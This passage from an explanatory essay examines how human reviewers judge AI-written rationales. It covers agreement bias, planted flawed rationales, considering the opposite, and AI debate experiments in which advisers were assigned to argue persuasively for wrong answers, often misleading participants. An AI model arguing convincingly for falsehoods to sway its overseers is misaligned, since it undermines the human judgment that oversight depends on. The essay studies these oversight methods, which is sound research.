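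Making a provisional decision before seeing the AI's advice seems to add little time. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI tool, and having to decide provisionally first did not lengthen the task. But the radiologists who decided first found the AI advice less useful. The provisional decision can also be wrong. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) found that pathologists gave more weight to AI advice when it matched their own mistaken first estimate. A handler who wrongly writes "river" and then reads "river" in the rationale may take the match as confirmation.

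All these experiments used AI assessments or advice, and none measured ratings of a rationale's support. They suggest that recording a reviewer's opinion early helps protect it from the system's influence. In the agreement effect, however, her opinion influences her grade, and Deans-Browne and Singmann found this effect equally large whether people stated their beliefs before or after rating arguments. An early record is therefore useful for measuring the agreement effect but probably does little to reduce it.

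### Separate questions and hidden conclusions

If a review form asks only for an overall quality grade, a handler who doubts that the river flooded can express her doubt only by lowering the grade. The form could instead ask three questions: how strongly the premises would favour refusing the claim if they were true, whether they are true, and whether she would refuse the claim. She could then answer "strongly", "no" and "no" without contradicting herself.

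The evidence for asking separate questions is mixed and comes from work on other kinds of argument. Agreement affected the ratings of Koehler's scientists less when they answered specific questions about a study than when they judged its overall quality. But when Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues asked people how well the evidence supported a conclusion, agreement still raised their ratings. Neither study compared asking one question with asking three about the same arguments. The extra answers take time, especially if the handler has to check the premises. She may also give all three the same grade out of habit, and if her answers always rise and fall together, the extra questions add no information.

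A more drastic measure is to hide the conclusion until the reviewer has read the premises and written down which decision they favour and how strongly. In a study by Evans and colleagues, students made fewer errors when they worked from the premises to the conclusion, though nobody had assigned them that order.

Hiding the conclusion of an AI rationale is difficult because the text tends to give it away. Mikhailov and colleagues found that readers could usually tell from an AI judge's reasons alone which answer it had preferred. The handler also has to consider some conclusion to judge how well the premises support it. The insurer could instead hide only the system's choice, by showing her both "refuse" and "pay" and asking how strongly the premises favour each. That would stop her from deferring to the system, but not from favouring the decision she already prefers.

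*Confirmation bias* describes the ideal judge of a debate between AI systems as someone who has neutral prior beliefs and doesn't know which side the model under review favours. According to the paper, organisations probably can't arrange this often. Judges may already have seen the model's answer or may guess it, and someone hired to evaluate a system may assume it is highly competent.

### Pairs and planted rationales

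The insurer could also write two rationales from the same evidence, one for refusing the claim and one for paying it. Suppose the file contains a gauge reading showing that the river peaked at six o'clock, a neighbour's statement that the hall was wet by four, and a plumber's invoice for a cracked pipe. The insurer would emphasise the height of the river in the rationale for refusal, and the timing and the pipe in the rationale for payment.

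On average, handlers who would refuse the claim rate the case for refusal 2 points above the case for payment, while handlers who would pay rate it 1 point below. Both groups read the same texts, so if they had judged only support, the difference should have been about the same in each group. The 3-point gap therefore reflects their opinions, or whatever led to those opinions. The insurer can run this check without deciding which rationale is better, but the check can't reveal a flaw that both groups miss.

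Mahoney used a similar design when he gave referees manuscripts with the same methods but opposite results. For AI rationales, the closest tests have used two-sided explanations, which produced mixed results, and debates between AI systems.

Planted rationales can show when every reviewer misses a flaw, because whoever writes them knows where the flaws are. The most informative ones are sound rationales for conclusions the reviewer rejects and faulty rationales for conclusions she accepts. In ordinary work, nobody is likely to notice when she passes a bad argument for the right decision. Park and colleagues planted errors in AI reasoning, but they did not match the errors to each participant's opinions.

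An experiment by Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, comes close to doing so. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical views. Participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, they then questioned a single AI adviser, which the researchers had assigned to argue for one answer whether or not it was correct. The table shows how often participants ended up agreeing with the adviser, calculated from the paper's accuracy figures.

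| | Adviser agreed with the participant's first answer | Adviser disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser was right | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Adviser was wrong | 81.1% | 50.7% |

On average, agreement made a difference of about 23 percentage points and correctness about 16. The mainstream group was worst at telling right advice from wrong when the adviser agreed with them. They sided with it 91.2 per cent of the time when it was right and 90.7 per cent when it was wrong, though the second figure comes from only 43 sessions.

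These figures concern judgments of whether a claim is true, so they do not cleanly measure bias in judging arguments. A participant who ignored the adviser and kept her first answer would also seem to be swayed by agreement. The adviser could also have argued well for a false claim. An insurer that planted its own rationales could avoid both problems by asking reviewers to rate how well each rationale supports its conclusion and by controlling the flaws in the rationales.

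Planting flawed rationales also has drawbacks. Experts have to write flaws as subtle as the ones a fluent system produces, because obvious mistakes would make the handlers look better than they are. Staff must remove every planted rationale before it affects a real family. Handlers who know about the plants may also become more suspicious of all rationales, so the insurer should count the sound ones they reject as well as the faulty ones they catch.

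### Considering the opposite

Some measures try to change how the reviewer thinks. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed in *Considering the opposite* that many biased judgments occur because people fail to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They tested this in two experiments, one on how people assess new evidence about social issues and one on how they check their impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite and gave others materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

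One reason may be that people who are asked to be fair believe they already are. *Bias in bias recognition* reports that people think existing beliefs bias others but not themselves. The handler could more easily act on a specific question, such as "Would I give this grade if the same evidence had favoured paying?"

The instruction might still produce form B instead of form A. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two ways considering the opposite could work. People may settle midway between two possibilities, or they may feel less certain and choose the middle of the scale. Either would moderate an extreme opinion, but a reviewer who did this with every rationale would also mark good ones down and bad ones up.

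The effect of considering the opposite can also be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had started from a high anchor, a figure that tends to pull later ratings upwards, rated a supplier's cost at 5.75 after considering the opposite and 6.21 without doing so, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Their ratings of the supplier's service did not detectably change.

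Specifying what the reviewer should write down may help. Wolfe and Britt, in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, had 86 people research and argue one side of a proposal. Instructions to do balanced research increased their use of information from the other side. People's notes predicted how one-sided their essays were, but the way they searched did not. A handler could open both the surveyor's report and the plumber's invoice but make notes on only one, so the form should have space for notes on both.

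The handler could write the opposing case herself or receive one. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* compares these approaches for people who had read about an invented study. One group had to write at least three arguments for the opposite hypothesis, and another had to think about three arguments they were given. With AI rationales, a system could supply the opposing case in seconds, but the handler would then depend on it to choose the right objections.

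Recchia and colleagues cited Lord and colleagues' work as a reason for showing people AI arguments for both answers. Seeing both arguments made people less willing to follow the model but did not detectably improve their ability to tell when it was right. The idea that simply telling reviewers to consider the opposite would help is still an inference from other fields.

A reviewer can also follow the instruction without changing her mind. *What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026) considers this problem in a study of police investigations. Participants told to look for evidence against their theory might have just repeated the instruction when proposing next steps. The paper argues against this explanation, because people often proposed looking for such evidence without being told to. An insurer should still judge the measure by its effect on grades, since a handler can fill in a box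 labelled "case for paying" and leave her grade as it was.

### Two systems argue before a human judge

In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Each system can answer the other's points, which a fixed two-sided explanation does not allow.

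Rahman and colleagues compared debate with the single adviser described above, using 448 sessions of each. Participants first recorded their answer and how confident they were. They could then question the debaters or the adviser over three rounds. The debaters and the adviser were all copies of GPT-4o with access to sources. This table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after these rounds.

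| Participants | Debate | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Mainstream and sceptical participants both improved by about 7 points with debate, although Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate helped mainstream participants most. Mainstream participants finished 15.2 points higher with debate than with one adviser, a statistically significant difference, and sceptical participants finished 4.7 points higher (p = 0.2, not significant). The measured advantage over one adviser was larger for mainstream participants because the single adviser made them worse. A direct test of whether the advantage of debate differed between the groups was not significant (p = 0.13).

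The paper's figures also show that debate's overall advantage came from participants who started with a right answer. They abandoned it 15 per cent of the time with debate, compared with 31 per cent with one adviser. Participants who started with a wrong answer corrected it at about the same rate in both conditions, 45 per cent with debate and 46 per cent with one adviser. Debate therefore improved discrimination between right and wrong answers, which is the kind of gain the insurer's audit is meant to detect.

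Debate's advantage depends on how often the adviser is wrong. In this experiment the adviser argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Participants finished with the right answer in 84 per cent of sessions when the adviser was right and 37 per cent when it was wrong. If they responded the same way to an adviser that was right 70 per cent of the time, they would score 0.70 × 84 + 0.30 × 37 ≈ 70 per cent, the same as with debate. With an adviser more reliable than that, they would do better than with debate, although debate would still protect them better when the adviser was wrong.

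*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) tested a larger group on less familiar topics. The 507 participants each judged only one dispute, drawn from ten scientific and technical developments. They first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had developed aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two specific statements, such as that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded exploratory research. After two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, participants chose again.

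| Participants' general belief | Debate | One adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 61.7 → 70.2 | 60.4 → 58.3 |
| Wrong | 20.0 → 44.4 | 37.5 → 34.4 |
| All | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |

The overall improvement with debate was significant. A single adviser did not improve accuracy but raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The improvement of 16 points probably overstates the effect of debate. The debate group happened to start 10 points below the other group, before reading any arguments, and finished only 9 points above it, which is little more than one standard error. Two further groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others. Across all three groups, 324 people improved from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent, so 10 points is a better estimate. The answer key also has a weakness, because the researchers wrote the statements themselves and no experts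 checked them. One statement they marked as true, that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, is debatable.

Neither study asked participants to rate how well each argument supported its conclusion. A participant could pick the right answer and still dismiss the other side's better points because she disagreed with them.

An organisation might hope to avoid human opinions by using AI judges. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of their human participants, and these judges were right in up to 78.5 per cent of debates, compared with 70.1 per cent for people. Carro and colleagues found less consistent results. Without any assigned belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent after debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a change that just missed statistical significance. When assigned the wrong general belief, Claude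 Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent. But the researchers had instructed it both to answer from that perspective and to revise it for good reasons, so it may have been role-playing. The paper's title is also too sweeping, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly when they had assigned beliefs.

Combining several human judges worked better. After collecting individual answers, Carro and colleagues sorted them into groups of three and weighted each vote by the person's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8 per cent before the debate to 65.3 per cent after it. But groups in which most members had started with the wrong general belief were right only 44.4 per cent of the time after the debate. Three handlers who learned the job in the same office, and who all think that families exaggerate flood damage, could reject a good argument as easily as one of them could alone.
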